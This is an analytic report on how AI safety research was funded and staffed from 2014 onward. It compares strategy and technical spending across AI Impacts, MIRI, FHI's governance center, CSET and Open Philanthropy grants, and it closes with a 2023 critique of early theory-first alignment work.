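In December 2017, Larks put AI Impacts' budget at around $60,000. That is about three times Farquhar's forecast, which covered only the part of the FLI grant that his standard schedule placed in 2017. According to Grace, the FLI money was for a year ending in September 2016, so the group had probably spent it by then. Its 2017 budget must have come mostly from elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's $32,000 would have covered about half, and smaller donors presumably paid for much of the rest.

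Strategy money paid through MIRI can look like technical funding. Both 2019 recommendations name MIRI as the receiving charity, although MIRI is not among the organizations recommended for support in the published list. Adding up that list by recipient would credit MIRI with $100,000 meant for forecasting. Individual donors also gave through MIRI, and AI Impacts asked those who sent checks to write "AI Impacts" on the memo line so that MIRI would know where to direct the money.

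Counting all payments to MIRI as technical research causes only a tiny error for the field as a whole. The 2018 grant was worth $50,000 a year, less than 3% of what MIRI spent in 2017. The error matters much more for forecasting, because AI Impacts is the only entry in Farquhar's list devoted mainly to that subject. Leaving it out could make it look as if donors spent almost nothing on forecasting.

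### A survey that reached far beyond its budget

Before 2017, few people noticed AI Impacts' work. Larks found some of it quite interesting, including an estimate of how many simulated human brains the world's computers could run, but said the group did not have a strong publishing record.

That changed with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the survey of machine-learning researchers that AI Impacts ran with colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and elsewhere. FHI reported that Altmetric, which tracks mentions of academic papers in the news and online, ranked it the 16th most discussed paper of 2017 across all fields.

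Larks saw two uses for the survey. It gave some basis for decisions that depend on how soon advanced AI arrives, and it could show that worrying about the risks was respectable and mainstream. The results were more mixed on the second point than the publicity might suggest. According to Larks, most respondents found the argument for catastrophic risk somewhat plausible but doubted that anyone could do much about it in the short term. Researchers from Asia expected human-level AI considerably sooner than Americans did.

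The survey is a good example of strategy work that cost little and attracted wide attention, but AI Impacts' $60,000 budget did not cover its full cost. Evans worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Allan Dafoe was a professor at Yale, and their employers paid for their time. FHI called the survey "the FHI paper" when announcing the ranking. Dividing the survey's attention by AI Impacts' budget would therefore make the group look more cost-effective than it was. A high place in the ranking shows that people talked about the paper, not that anyone acted on it.

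AI Impacts has since repeated the survey. Open Philanthropy later gave the group $345,000 for an expert survey on progress in AI, more than all known grants and recommendations for AI Impacts from 2015 to 2019 combined.

### Why strategy spending lagged

Farquhar argued that funding for non-technical work had not kept up with the field because there was no clear way to train people for it. A student who wanted to do technical safety research could take a degree in machine learning, but it was much less clear what a future AI strategist should study. He suggested creating a master's or doctoral course for this at an existing university, and warned that without more people the field might lack good guidance for policymakers on long-run strategy.

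A reader extended the argument by asking whether strategy had anything like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere that set out technical research problems a machine-learning specialist could start on. A newcomer to strategy would want to know what the work was, what skills it needed and which questions were open. One person replied that such a document would be useful and suggested that SAIRC could write it. Others pointed to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to a 2014 blog post by Luke Muehlhauser that listed possible strategy studies. Both are decent starting points, but they don't amount to much of a training program.

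Some evidence supports Farquhar's explanation. CSER had published no research on its website by December 2016, and Larks understood that it had had trouble hiring. AI Impacts apparently did not need more money then. These facts fit a shortage of suitable people better than a shortage of funds.

The Global Politics of AI group is some evidence against this. Dafoe and Carrick Flynn of FHI had set it up in 2016, and it already had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. Farquhar guessed that it spent $0.02m that year and noted that such groups paid little or nothing. Volunteers are not trained researchers, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that some people were willing to do strategy work before there were many salaries for it, and that spending figures understate how much was done.

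Donors' preferences may also have contributed. Larks valued mathematical research highly and wrote that "mankind cannot live on strategy white papers alone". Larks also thought lobbying governments before AI researchers agreed about the risks could turn those researchers against regulation, as in the quarrels over genetically modified food. This objection applies more to political campaigning than to strategy research, and Larks praised several strategy papers. Still, a donor who held this view would probably give to technical groups first, and a new master's course would not change that preference.

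The choices of a few funders and employers explain much of the gap in 2016 without any theory about training. FLI grants to academics and new spending by companies account for about 90% of that year's growth in technical spending. FLI chose mostly technical projects, and the companies were hiring for their own research teams. A shortage of strategists might have affected FLI's choices if few good ones applied, but it can hardly explain why DeepMind hired more safety researchers.

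Farquhar's claim that non-technical funding lagged holds only for strategy work in 2015 and 2016. If ethics, outreach and rationality training count too, the non-technical share of his totals was 28% in 2015 and 29% in 2016, so it kept pace with the field. For 2017 he forecast growth of 43% in strategy spending and 21% in technical spending, which would have begun to close the gap.

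## 2018 and 2019: governance research gets its own centers and large grants

Nobody appears to have continued Farquhar's table beyond his forecast for 2017, so figures for 2018 and 2019 have to come from annual reports, grant pages and one rough estimate of funding by cause. These figures are too incomplete to calculate a strategy share for 2018. For 2019, the share ranges from 14% to 87%, depending mostly on how one counts two Open Philanthropy grants: $55m to found a policy center at Georgetown University and $30m to OpenAI.

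### FHI's governance program

FHI launched its governance program in late 2017 under Allan Dafoe, who had helped set up the largely unpaid Global Politics of AI group the year before. In 2018 the program renamed itself the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), partly to signal that it had grown a lot and planned to keep growing.

Much of its early work concerned security. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report led by Miles Brundage, surveyed how people could use AI to do harm and how others might predict or prevent it. Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on faulty software, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

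In 2019 the center's governance research moved further into public policy. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI and who should regulate it. Other researchers proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share much of their profits if they ever captured an extremely large part of the world economy. Jade Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer used historical evidence to argue that export controls are a poor way for the United States to keep a lead in AI.

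GovAI's annual reports give few details about its finances. In its 2018 report, GovAI disclosed $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which it held jointly with Zhang. It also thanked Open Philanthropy and the Leverhulme Trust. The following year, GovAI again named its main funders but gave no amounts. Neither report includes a budget.

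Staff costs give a rough idea of the missing figure. In 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers and the equivalent of one and a half project managers. At $128,000 each, the upper end of what a researcher cost FHI in 2014, they would have cost about $0.8m. In 2019, it had seven researchers and the same number of managers, which raises the estimate to about $1.1m. Pay had probably gone up since 2014, though some of the researchers may have been doctoral students, who cost less. About $1m a year is a reasonable guess.

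### Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI

Open Philanthropy was probably GovAI's largest funder, but its grants to FHI don't show how much went to AI governance.

| Grant | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, 2016 | £88,922 | Hiring Piers Millett |
| General support, March 2017 | £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) | Reserves and junior staff |
| Global catastrophic risks, July 2018 | Up to £13,428,434 | AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy |

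Only the first grant was for work on a single subject. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), FHI planned to put £1m of the 2017 grant into its reserves and spend the rest on junior staff. FHI depended on large academic grants that arrived irregularly, and reserves would let it make job offers without waiting for the next one. Open Philanthropy later said that the grant had helped pay for part of the governance program, but did not say how large a part. If FHI followed its plan, at most £0.62m was available for the program without drawing on the reserves.

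The same page casts doubt on Farquhar's forecast that FHI and SAIRC would spend $1.80m on AI strategy alone in 2017. It puts FHI's total spending in March of that year at around £1m, or $1.23m at the grant's exchange rate. If the two had spent only $1.23m on strategy, strategy's share for 2017 would have been 18% instead of 24%. FHI planned to grow during the year, but it also worked on other subjects.

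The 2018 award is even harder to divide. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists the largest parts as an education and training program led by Owen Cotton-Barratt and funding to keep and attract staff in biosecurity and AI governance, but gives no amounts for them. Open Philanthropy also lists grants to FHI of $1,586,224 for a research scholars program and $939,263 for doctoral positions, both of which could have supported people working on several subjects.

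Sources differ on the size of the 2018 award. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reported an up-front commitment of £6m, with more to follow as FHI recruited staff. Open Philanthropy's page lists $12.25m as committed, after five revisions, the last in January 2021. At the exchange rate of the 2017 grant, the up-front commitment was worth about $7.4m and the £13.3m maximum about $16.5m. A tally by award date could therefore enter $7.4m, $12.25m or $16.5m for 2018.

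All of these figures are far more than FHI spent that year. Even the $12.25m is about $4.1m a year over three years, more than three times FHI's total spending in early 2017, and FHI had trouble hiring fast enough to use the money.

Adding up the grants that Open Philanthropy filed under risks from advanced AI would count money for other subjects and miss much of the money for GovAI. That category includes the 2017 grant, although most of the money went to reserves that FHI could use for any subject. It leaves out the 2018 award, which Open Philanthropy filed under global catastrophic risks even though some of it was for AI governance.

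### The Future of Life Institute's 2018 grants

The Future of Life Institute's second grant round is much easier to break down, because *Making a Difference*, the institute's annual report for 2018, lists the title and amount of each grant. In July 2018 the institute awarded $2m from Elon Musk to ten projects on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. In all, 181 teams had asked for a total of $47m. The table groups the grants by title, so the categories are approximate.

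| Category | Projects | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Dafoe's governance program; incentives to keep safety agreements in an AI race | $500,747 | 25% |
| Unclear | Types of general AI and their risks | $220,000 | 11% |
| Theoretical | Formal study of controlling a universal AI; a guide to utility functions | $354,289 | 18% |
| Other technical | Five projects, including learning people's values and verifying human-AI systems | $925,000 | 46% |
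| **Total** | | **$2,000,036** | **100%** |

The project on AI races, led by The Anh Han at Teesside University, received $224,747. Like *Racing to the Precipice*, it counts as governance research. José Hernández-Orallo's project on types of general AI could count as strategy or technical work. If it counts as strategy, strategy received 36% of the round.

Governance received more money than theory in a round that mainly sought technical research. Theory received 18% of the whole round, or 24% of the technical money if the unclear project is counted as technical. Governance and theory together, the non-experimental work, received 43% of the round. The governance grants were still small in dollars compared with the $1.5m that FLI had given SAIRC alone in 2015.

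The list places Dafoe at Yale, where he had been a professor, but GovAI, the Oxford center, counted his $276,000 grant as its own funding. Sorting the grants by university would therefore miss FLI's support for GovAI. FLI said most of the $3m it spent in 2018 went to the ten new teams, though the teams may have spent much of it later.

### MIRI's spending

MIRI was still much larger than GovAI. It spent just over $3.75m in 2018, compared with a budget of $2.1m for 2017. GovAI's estimated $0.8m was less than a quarter of MIRI's 2018 spending.

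| MIRI | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1m | Budget |
| 2018 | $3.75m | Actual spending |
| 2019 | $3.5m | Forecast made in 2017 |

The 2018 figure includes about $300,000 for securing, renovating and furnishing a new office. It also covers internships, recruitment workshops and software development, so not all of it was spent on theory. The forecast for 2019 is almost certainly too low, because MIRI had already spent more than that in 2018 and was trying to add ten researchers by the end of 2019.

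### The $55m grant for CSET

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55m over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. This was about six times what Farquhar had expected the whole AI safety field to spend in 2017.

CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had led IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Much of the founding team came from government and national security. William Hannas, for example, had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at a CIA office that studied public sources. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy itself.

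The center planned to follow technology in countries that mattered to US policymakers, write briefings with practical policy options, and train people for government work. It would begin with AI and security. Campus Technology's *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* (2019) described it as an AI and policy hub within the university's school of foreign service.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why a funder worried about AI risk would pay for the center. If AI kept advancing quickly, governments would face more pressure to act, through regulation or large funding decisions. Their choices could greatly change the risks, but the details were hard to foresee, so it would help to have well-informed advisers in place before the important decisions.

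Open Philanthropy was especially worried that security officials equated technological superiority with safety. It drew on *Technology Roulette*, a report by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. A country that is ahead in AI can still suffer an accident, end up in an arms race, or face a crisis where each side feels it must strike before it loses its weapons. Trying only to stay ahead could make all three more likely.

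Open Philanthropy had reservations about the grant. The risks from AI were still speculative and poorly understood, so it might be too early to give useful advice. CSET could also encourage premature, harmful regulation by drawing attention to AI, and the case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny staying. Open Philanthropy still thought the grant was a very good bet, under its approach of accepting failures for the chance of a few large successes.

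Split evenly, the grant comes to $11m a year, but CSET probably spent less than that in 2019 because it had to hire its staff first. Its spending presumably rose later. Open Philanthropy added $8m in January 2021 and another $38.92m that August. Good Ventures described the $8m as extra support particularly for work on security and AI. CSET put the August grant at $42m and expected its funding to last through 2025. The three grants on Open Philanthropy's page total about $102m, or $14.6m a year over seven years.

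### Whether CSET counts as AI safety

The best reason to count CSET is that Open Philanthropy classified the grant under risks from advanced AI and justified it by citing the accidents and arms races that AI might cause. CSET's subject also fits the definition of governance research, since national policy strongly affects how people build and use AI.

CSET also had close ties to the existing governance field. Remco Zwetsloot worked with both GovAI and CSET in 2019, and in 2020 GovAI listed Toner and Carrick Flynn as affiliates who worked at CSET. Counting GovAI but leaving out all of CSET would include and exclude some of the same people.

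However, governance research isn't necessarily AI safety work. Farquhar had left out near-term AI policy. CSET's stated subject was security and emerging technology in general, with an initial focus on AI. Two of CSET's 2019 reports, which GovAI listed among its affiliates' publications, were about keeping AI talent in the United States and strengthening the country's AI workforce. Those are reasonable subjects for a security think tank, but they have little direct connection to preventing a catastrophe, and such work could even speed up AI development.

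A defender of the grant could reply, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh had about FHI's insurance project, that officials will listen to warnings about AI only from people who have already been useful to them. This is a good reason to count the grant as part of the cost of reducing AI risk, but not to classify a report on the AI workforce as AI safety research.

A comparison with 2014 to 2017 works better without most of CSET's funding, because Farquhar's rule would probably have excluded it. It makes more sense to include that funding when estimating how much donors paid to reduce AI risk.

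### An estimate of $40m for the field

The best available total for 2019 comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It put funding for work on potential risks from AI at $40m a year, or 10% of the $416m that it attributed to effective altruism, the movement to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

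To estimate the $40m, the author first averaged Open Philanthropy's grants in each area over 2017 to 2019, because many were large and covered several years, and made minor adjustments. He then added a guess of $30m a year for other donors to long-term causes and to effective altruism itself, which he divided among the causes based on his impressions. He called the results extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved.

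The post doesn't mention CSET, but the $40m estimate almost certainly includes its grant, because Open Philanthropy awarded it within the three years and filed it under AI risk. Spread over those years, the $55m grant comes to $18.3m a year, nearly half of the estimate. Without it, the estimate falls to about $21.7m.

Some of GovAI's funding is probably missing from the estimate, since Open Philanthropy filed FHI's 2018 award under global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours listed other such risks separately and may have counted the FHI money there. The estimate also leaves out donors who don't identify with effective altruism, as well as what companies spent on their own safety researchers. Farquhar included company spending, so the rise from his $9.09m for 2017 to $40m for 2019 partly reflects a change of method and doesn't show that the field grew more than fourfold.

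### Strategy's share in 2019, four ways

Calculating strategy's share of 2019 spending also requires a figure for strategy spending outside CSET. This report assumes about $3m, based on Farquhar's forecast of $2.14m for 2017 plus roughly $1m for GovAI. That assumption does not come from budgets and may be too high, since his forecast for FHI probably was. The table uses $21.7m for all AI safety spending apart from CSET, including the $3m.

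| | CSET left out | CSET counted |
|---|---|---|
| CSET spread at $11m a year | $3m of $21.7m: **14%** | $14m of $32.7m: **43%** |
| CSET booked at award | $3m of $21.7m: **14%** | $58m of $76.7m: **76%** |

The two figures without CSET are the same because the timing of its grant matters only if the grant is counted. Including CSET raises strategy from a small part of the field to either a little under half or about three quarters, depending on when the grant is booked.

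The $3m assumption matters much less than CSET does. Halving it lowers the 43% to 38% and the 76% to 74%, while doubling it raises them to 52% and 80%. If CSET spent only $5m in its first year, the 43% drops to 30%. Counting a quarter of its $11m as AI safety work, which is one way to apply Farquhar's treatment of mixed organizations, gives 24%, the same as his forecast for 2017.

Using the $40m without adjusting it can easily give a worse answer. Dividing CSET's full $55m by $40m gives 138%, because the $40m includes only a third of the award. Adding $11m for CSET to the $40m is a less obvious mistake, but it counts the center twice.

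### The OpenAI grant distorts the technical side

Open Philanthropy's $30m grant to OpenAI in 2017 creates the same problem for technical research. The grant was general support over three years, so OpenAI could use it to make AI more capable as well as safer. Counting all $30m as technical safety research is at least as doubtful as counting all of CSET as AI safety strategy.

Farquhar's $9.09m forecast for 2017 clearly doesn't include the $30m grant. Adding $10m for that year cuts strategy's share from 24% to 11%, and adding the full $30m cuts it to 5%, ignoring a small overlap with the OpenAI safety researchers he had already counted. If each grant is counted in full in the year it was awarded, strategy would appear to jump from 5% of the field in 2017 to most of it in 2019, largely because of one grant to a company and another to a university.

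The $40m estimate probably also includes the OpenAI grant, counted at $10m a year. Together with CSET, it would make up about $28m of the estimate, leaving less than $12m for everyone else. The next table shows strategy's share in 2019 without the OpenAI money. Counting each grant entirely in the year it was awarded would also exclude that money from 2019, because the OpenAI grant was awarded in 2017.

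| | CSET left out | CSET counted |
|---|---|---|
| Both grants spread, OpenAI counted | 14% | 43% |
| Both grants spread, OpenAI left out | 26% | 62% |
| Both grants booked at award | 26% | 87% |

The lowest figure, 14%, comes from counting the OpenAI grant but not the CSET grant. The highest, 87%, comes from including CSET and tallying grants by award date, which puts the CSET grant in 2019 but not the OpenAI grant. A fairer method is to spread both grants over the years they fund and treat them the same way, which gives 43% if both are counted and 26% if neither is.

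Even those shares are probably somewhat high, because the denominator leaves out most company spending. If companies spent $5m of their own money on safety research in 2019, about three times Farquhar's figure for 2016, the shares would be 37% with both grants included and 18% with neither.

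## The same years counted by staff and by papers

Counting people and papers avoids having to assign each grant to a year. The counts are also unaffected by the higher cost of industry researchers, which Farquhar put at $300,000 a year each, compared with at most $128,000 at FHI in 2014.

A single job change can therefore shift the totals. Jan Leike joined FHI in 2016 and later moved to DeepMind. Because Farquhar counted all of FHI's AI spending as strategy, a move like Leike's subtracts up to $128,000 from strategy and adds $300,000 to technical research, even if the researcher keeps doing the same work. On the 2016 totals, that would lower strategy's share from 23% to 20%.

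Farquhar thought such moves might have raised spending more than output, but added that a researcher could conceivably be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, in which case the extra spending would reflect extra value. Staff counts can't settle this because every researcher counts the same, however productive.

### Staff by year

The best staff figures for technical research are for the end of 2016. In his post for CEA, Farquhar counted seven research fellows at MIRI, which made it the largest technical group. He estimated three to four full-time equivalents at DeepMind and 0.5 to 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain. He probably meant that range for each of the last two, because his spending estimate leaves $0.60m for them together, enough for two people at the rate he used per person. The company figures rest on anecdotes about hiring, and DeepMind had not confirmed its number.

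| | Who counts | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Full-time technical researchers | 1 (start of year) | 4 (March) | 7 (end of year) | – | – | – |
| Companies | FTEs | 0 | 2.3 | 4–7 (end of year) | – | – | – |
| FHI, all subjects | See below | 12 | about 18 | about 24 | – | – | – |
| GovAI, within FHI | Full-time researchers | – | – | – | – | 5 | 7 |
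| AI Impacts | Researchers | – | 1 part-time | 1 part-time | – | – | – |
| GCRI | Full-time researchers | – | – | – | – | 1 | – |

A dash means there is no usable figure. The gaps make it impossible to calculate strategy's share of staff for any year except 2016, and even that takes some guesswork.

FHI's figures for 2014 and 2016 cover different groups, so they don't show that the institute doubled in size. The 12 people counted in 2014 were staff paid from FHI's budget, while the 24 counted in 2016 also included research associates, some of whom had jobs elsewhere. For example, Katja Grace ran AI Impacts and Allan Dafoe taught at Yale. Leike remained an associate after he left for DeepMind, so adding FHI's staff to DeepMind's could count him twice.

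The overall growth of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2016 is also a poor measure of its growth in AI strategy. FHI named seven people it had hired that year, but Miles Brundage was the only new AI strategy researcher.

### Turning the 2016 budget into people

Dividing spending by the cost of a researcher gives another estimate of the number of strategists. The next table does this for 2016, using FHI's cost of $128,000 per researcher for both strategists and academics. For MIRI, it uses the actual number of research fellows.

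| 2016 | Spending | Cost per researcher | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.75m | $250,000 | 7 |
| Companies | $1.60m | $300,000 | 5.3 |
| Academics in technical research | $1.22m | $128,000 (assumed) | 9.5 |
| Strategy groups | $1.50m | $128,000 (assumed) | 11.7 |
| **Total** | **$6.07m** | | **33.5** |
| **Strategy's share** | **25%** | | **35%** |

Companies make up 26% of this spending but only 16% of the researchers, so counting dollars overstates the work done in industry. MIRI, which did mostly theory, also has a larger share of the money (29%) than of the researchers (21%), even though theorists don't need much computing power. Its budget comes to $250,000 per research fellow, presumably because it also paid for administration, workshops and other staff. If three of those other staff did research, MIRI's share of researchers would rise to 27%, close to its share of the money.

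The figure of 11.7 strategists is probably too high. At $128,000 each, the $1.20m that Farquhar listed for FHI and SAIRC would have paid for about nine people, but it is hard to find nine AI strategists in FHI's review of the year. Nick Bostrom, Brundage and the project manager Carrick Flynn could count as full-time. Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg and Owen Cotton-Barratt also did some AI strategy alongside other projects, such as Ord's planned book on existential risk. Counting those three as half-time gives 4.5 strategists.

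FHI's technical staff could account for much of the difference. They included Stuart Armstrong, Owain Evans, Leike and Eric Drexler, who studied how AI systems might safely automate AI research. Counting Leike and Drexler as half-time gives the equivalent of three full-time technical researchers. The half-time figures are guesses, and some of SAIRC's money presumably paid for people at Cambridge.

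Counting 4.5 strategists at FHI and moving three of its researchers to the technical side lowers strategy's share of researchers from 35% to 22%, close to its share of the money. Spending figures understate strategy because strategy groups have lower costs, while treating all of FHI's AI work as strategy overstates it, and the two errors roughly cancel.

The number of academics could change the estimates more. Farquhar's $1.22m covered 21 projects, or about $58,000 each. If each project paid for one graduate student, there were 21 academics instead of 9.5, and the two estimates of strategy's share fall to 26% and 16%. Strategists were therefore probably between a sixth and a third of the field's researchers in 2016. That range excludes the volunteers in the Global Politics of AI group, whose hours nobody seems to have recorded.

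### Full-time staff and affiliates in governance research

Governance researchers are easier to count by 2018, at least at Oxford. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* separates the center's full-time researchers from its affiliates, many of whom came from other universities such as Yale and ETH Zurich. GovAI's *Annual Report 2019* lists a core team of seven, 16 affiliates and collaborators, and five summer fellows. Counting all three groups as staff would give the center 28 people in 2019 instead of seven.

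Many affiliates also appear on another organization's staff list, so adding up the lists would count them twice. Remco Zwetsloot worked with both GovAI and CSET, and by 2019 Brundage worked at OpenAI. GovAI included OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-2 language model among its affiliates' publications because Brundage was a co-author, so adding up the publication lists would count that announcement as governance work.

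The summer fellowship attracted more than 250 applications for its five places. Farquhar had argued two years earlier that strategy work lacked a supply of trained people. The number of applications doesn't show how many candidates were strong, but by 2019 many people wanted to try governance research. There may have been too few senior researchers to supervise them.

It is difficult to say who at CSER worked on AI. In late 2018 CSER reported hiring three researchers to work on foresight, biological risks and food security. The center also employed people who studied AI, such as Shahar Avin, a joint lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and ran workshops on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose between actions), which counts as technical research.

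Job titles are not a reliable guide either. CSER hired Luke Kemp to look for extreme technological risks of all kinds. In 2019, GovAI listed a paper by Kemp, Peter Cihon and Matthijs Maas on whether a single international body should govern AI. A staff count based on Kemp's job description would leave out this work, but counting him as a full-time AI strategist would overstate it.

The other strategy groups were tiny. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had one full-time researcher in 2018, its director Seth Baum, who also wrote about nuclear war and asteroids. Two people at AI Impacts co-wrote the 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, but the group's budget of about $60,000 would not have paid for one full-time researcher at FHI's 2014 rates.

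### How the paper database sorts research

The most useful count of papers comes from a bibliographic database that Riedel and Deibel released in December 2020 to help donors compare organizations. It covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel tried to include every formal publication from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organizations with a safety focus, and found about 360. They counted journal articles, conference papers, books, preprints and institutional reports as formal publications, but not blog posts.

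They sorted the papers into two groups. "Technical safety" covers designing and understanding AI systems. "Meta safety" includes forecasting, governance, policy and decisions about how to deploy AI, so it is close to strategy work as defined here. Philosophy can fall into either group. A paper on how an AI should reason counts as technical, while one on how people should use AI counts as meta.

Riedel and Deibel's technical group mixes theory and experiment. It includes decision theory, such as work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has predicted your choice before you make it. Their totals therefore show how many papers were about strategy but don't separate out the theoretical papers among the rest. They hoped to add finer categories later.

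Sorting papers one by one avoids labeling a whole organization as technical or strategic. In 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute reported three academic papers on AI strategy and named six in its section on technical research. Two thirds of these papers were therefore technical, whereas Farquhar classified all of FHI's AI research that year as strategy. The technical share of effort may have been different, because a short conference paper may take much less time than a long policy analysis.

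### How many papers, and in which year

Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from the safety organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. The fall is much smaller if one includes other organizations, and becomes a rise if one also includes web content.

| Technical papers | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal publications by safety organizations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal publications by all organizations | 92 | 82 |
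| With web content included | 125 | 161 |

They charted the yearly numbers of meta papers without listing them in the text, but reported that meta research had not fallen in 2020. Subtracting the 73 and 50 technical papers from the 360 publications leaves about 237, which include every meta paper from all five years and the technical papers from 2016 to 2018. Meta papers were therefore at most two thirds of the total, and probably well below that.

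A fall in technical papers raises the meta share even if the number of meta papers stays the same. If the safety organizations had published 40 meta papers in both years, the meta share would have risen from 35% in 2019 to 44% in 2020. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the technical decline and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. They suggested that the pandemic might have contributed, or that they had not yet found all the papers from 2020, but neither possibility explains why only technical research fell.

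Publication dates may explain part of the contrast. The database dates a preprint by its first appearance, then switches to the publication date once a journal or conference publishes it. In its report for 2019, GovAI claimed nine academic publications, six of which were papers for a conference in February 2020. Counted by publication date, those six would move to 2020, leaving three in 2019. This could account for some of the 2020 increase in meta conference papers that Riedel and Deibel found.

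A theory paper's category and year can differ even more between sources. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Ben Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares, is about decision theory. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Levinstein left in 2016, listed the paper under macrostrategy in that year's review. The database lists it as a technical paper from 2020, when a journal published it.

### Research that the count leaves out

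The database includes only papers motivated by the safety of transformative AI. Riedel and Deibel excluded work that researchers would probably have done without that concern. This makes sense, because a huge number of computer science papers might help with AI safety in some way. But theory and strategy papers pass this test more easily than experimental ones, because few people who weren't worried about superintelligent AI would write about its long-run governance, while many would still try to make an image classifier more reliable.

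A machine-learning researcher raised a related problem in the comments on the database. The database included a paper on making image classifiers robust that had coauthors at DeepMind, but omitted another from the same year that had the same first author, four times as many citations and no DeepMind coauthor. He also pointed to research on verification, which tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer. The database left out early university papers on this but included later DeepMind work on nearly identical topics.

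Riedel replied that a stricter reading would remove most of those DeepMind papers too. He also acknowledged that a paper's connection to transformative AI is easier to see when its authors mention it, as MIRI's usually do. One could treat the papers consistently by adding the missing university papers, which would lower the meta share, or by removing DeepMind's, which would raise it. The count of 73 technical papers for 2019 therefore depends a good deal on how one judges researchers' motives.

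Excluding web content undercounts forecasting the most. AI Impacts published much of its research on a blog and a set of public web pages. Riedel and Deibel included only the featured articles in their database, and they left all web content out of their yearly totals. The survey of machine-learning researchers counts because a journal published it, but most of the group's pages on topics such as hardware costs do not. The totals alone could therefore suggest that AI Impacts did almost nothing between surveys.

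Some governance research is missing for the same reason. In a 2019 article on the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI could cause harm without an accident or deliberate misuse, by pressuring decision-makers to take risks. The article is substantial strategy work, but it was neither a preprint nor a formal publication.

The paper totals also undercount theory. By 2020 MIRI no longer published its research by default, and its only entries in the database for that year were some blog posts and papers it had first released as preprints several years earlier. A count of papers therefore omits much of the work of one of the field's largest groups, though not all of that work was theory.

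These omissions don't cancel out. Including every AI Impacts page would make the field look more focused on strategy, and including MIRI's private work would probably make it look more theoretical. Including blog posts generally would add many more technical items, as the 2020 totals show, but Riedel and Deibel had collected blog posts haphazardly.

### The field in 2025

The non-technical share of AI safety staff rose from an estimated 25% in 2022 to 45% in 2025. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the field at about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work. A 2025 update raised the estimates to about 600 and 500.

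Some of the increase comes from government bodies that did not exist in 2019. The update lists 50 FTEs at the European AI Office and 25 in governance at the UK's AI Security Institute. GovAI, which had seven researchers in 2019, now had 40. CSET, whose founding grant dominates the 2019 spending figures, had only 20, though that was a guess at how many of its staff worked on AI safety.

But some of the growth comes only from a change in counting. The 2022 estimate included five people from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which listed 21 research fellows on its website. The 2025 update counted 25. One of the centre's staff replied that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant subjects. The update also included about 75 people at advocacy groups, whose work this report would not count as strategy research. Leaving out the advocates and three quarters of the Leverhulme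 staff reduces the non-technical share from 45% to about 40%.

The small groups are no easier to count now than they were in 2016. The 2022 estimate included five people working on policy and governance at the Future of Life Institute, but one reader said in the discussion that the institute's team page listed about two researchers. The estimate used Google Scholar profiles to find people outside the main organizations. About 45 profiles had the label "AI governance", but only about eight belonged to people it had not already counted.

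The graph in the 2025 update goes back to 2010, but it can't fill the gaps for 2014 to 2019 because it assumes that each organization has had the same number of staff since it was founded. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people, compared with about 50 on the graph, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The underlying list also counts FHI as ten technical researchers and no strategists, the reverse of what Farquhar did.

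## 2020 to 2026: how the period was described afterwards, and what a recount shows

Nora Belrose described the early field in an essay published in September 2023, during an online debate about whether governments should pause AI development. Belrose led research at the nonprofit EleutherAI on what happens inside neural networks. She opposed a pause, partly because she thought the years before 2020 had shown how badly safety research goes without capable systems to test.

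By her account, researchers had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study until OpenAI launched GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. Before then, she wrote, they did theoretical research and argued about philosophy on the forum LessWrong, "occasionally performing toy experiments in reinforcement learning". She wrote that MIRI had since admitted that its efforts had failed. She considered Stuart Russell's work on assistance games, which model an AI system that helps a person while learning what the person wants, mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. She also thought the core argument of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had aged poorly. In her view, these "theory-first efforts" had at best taught people very little about aligning powerful AI (making it do what people want), and at worst had spread misleading ideas.

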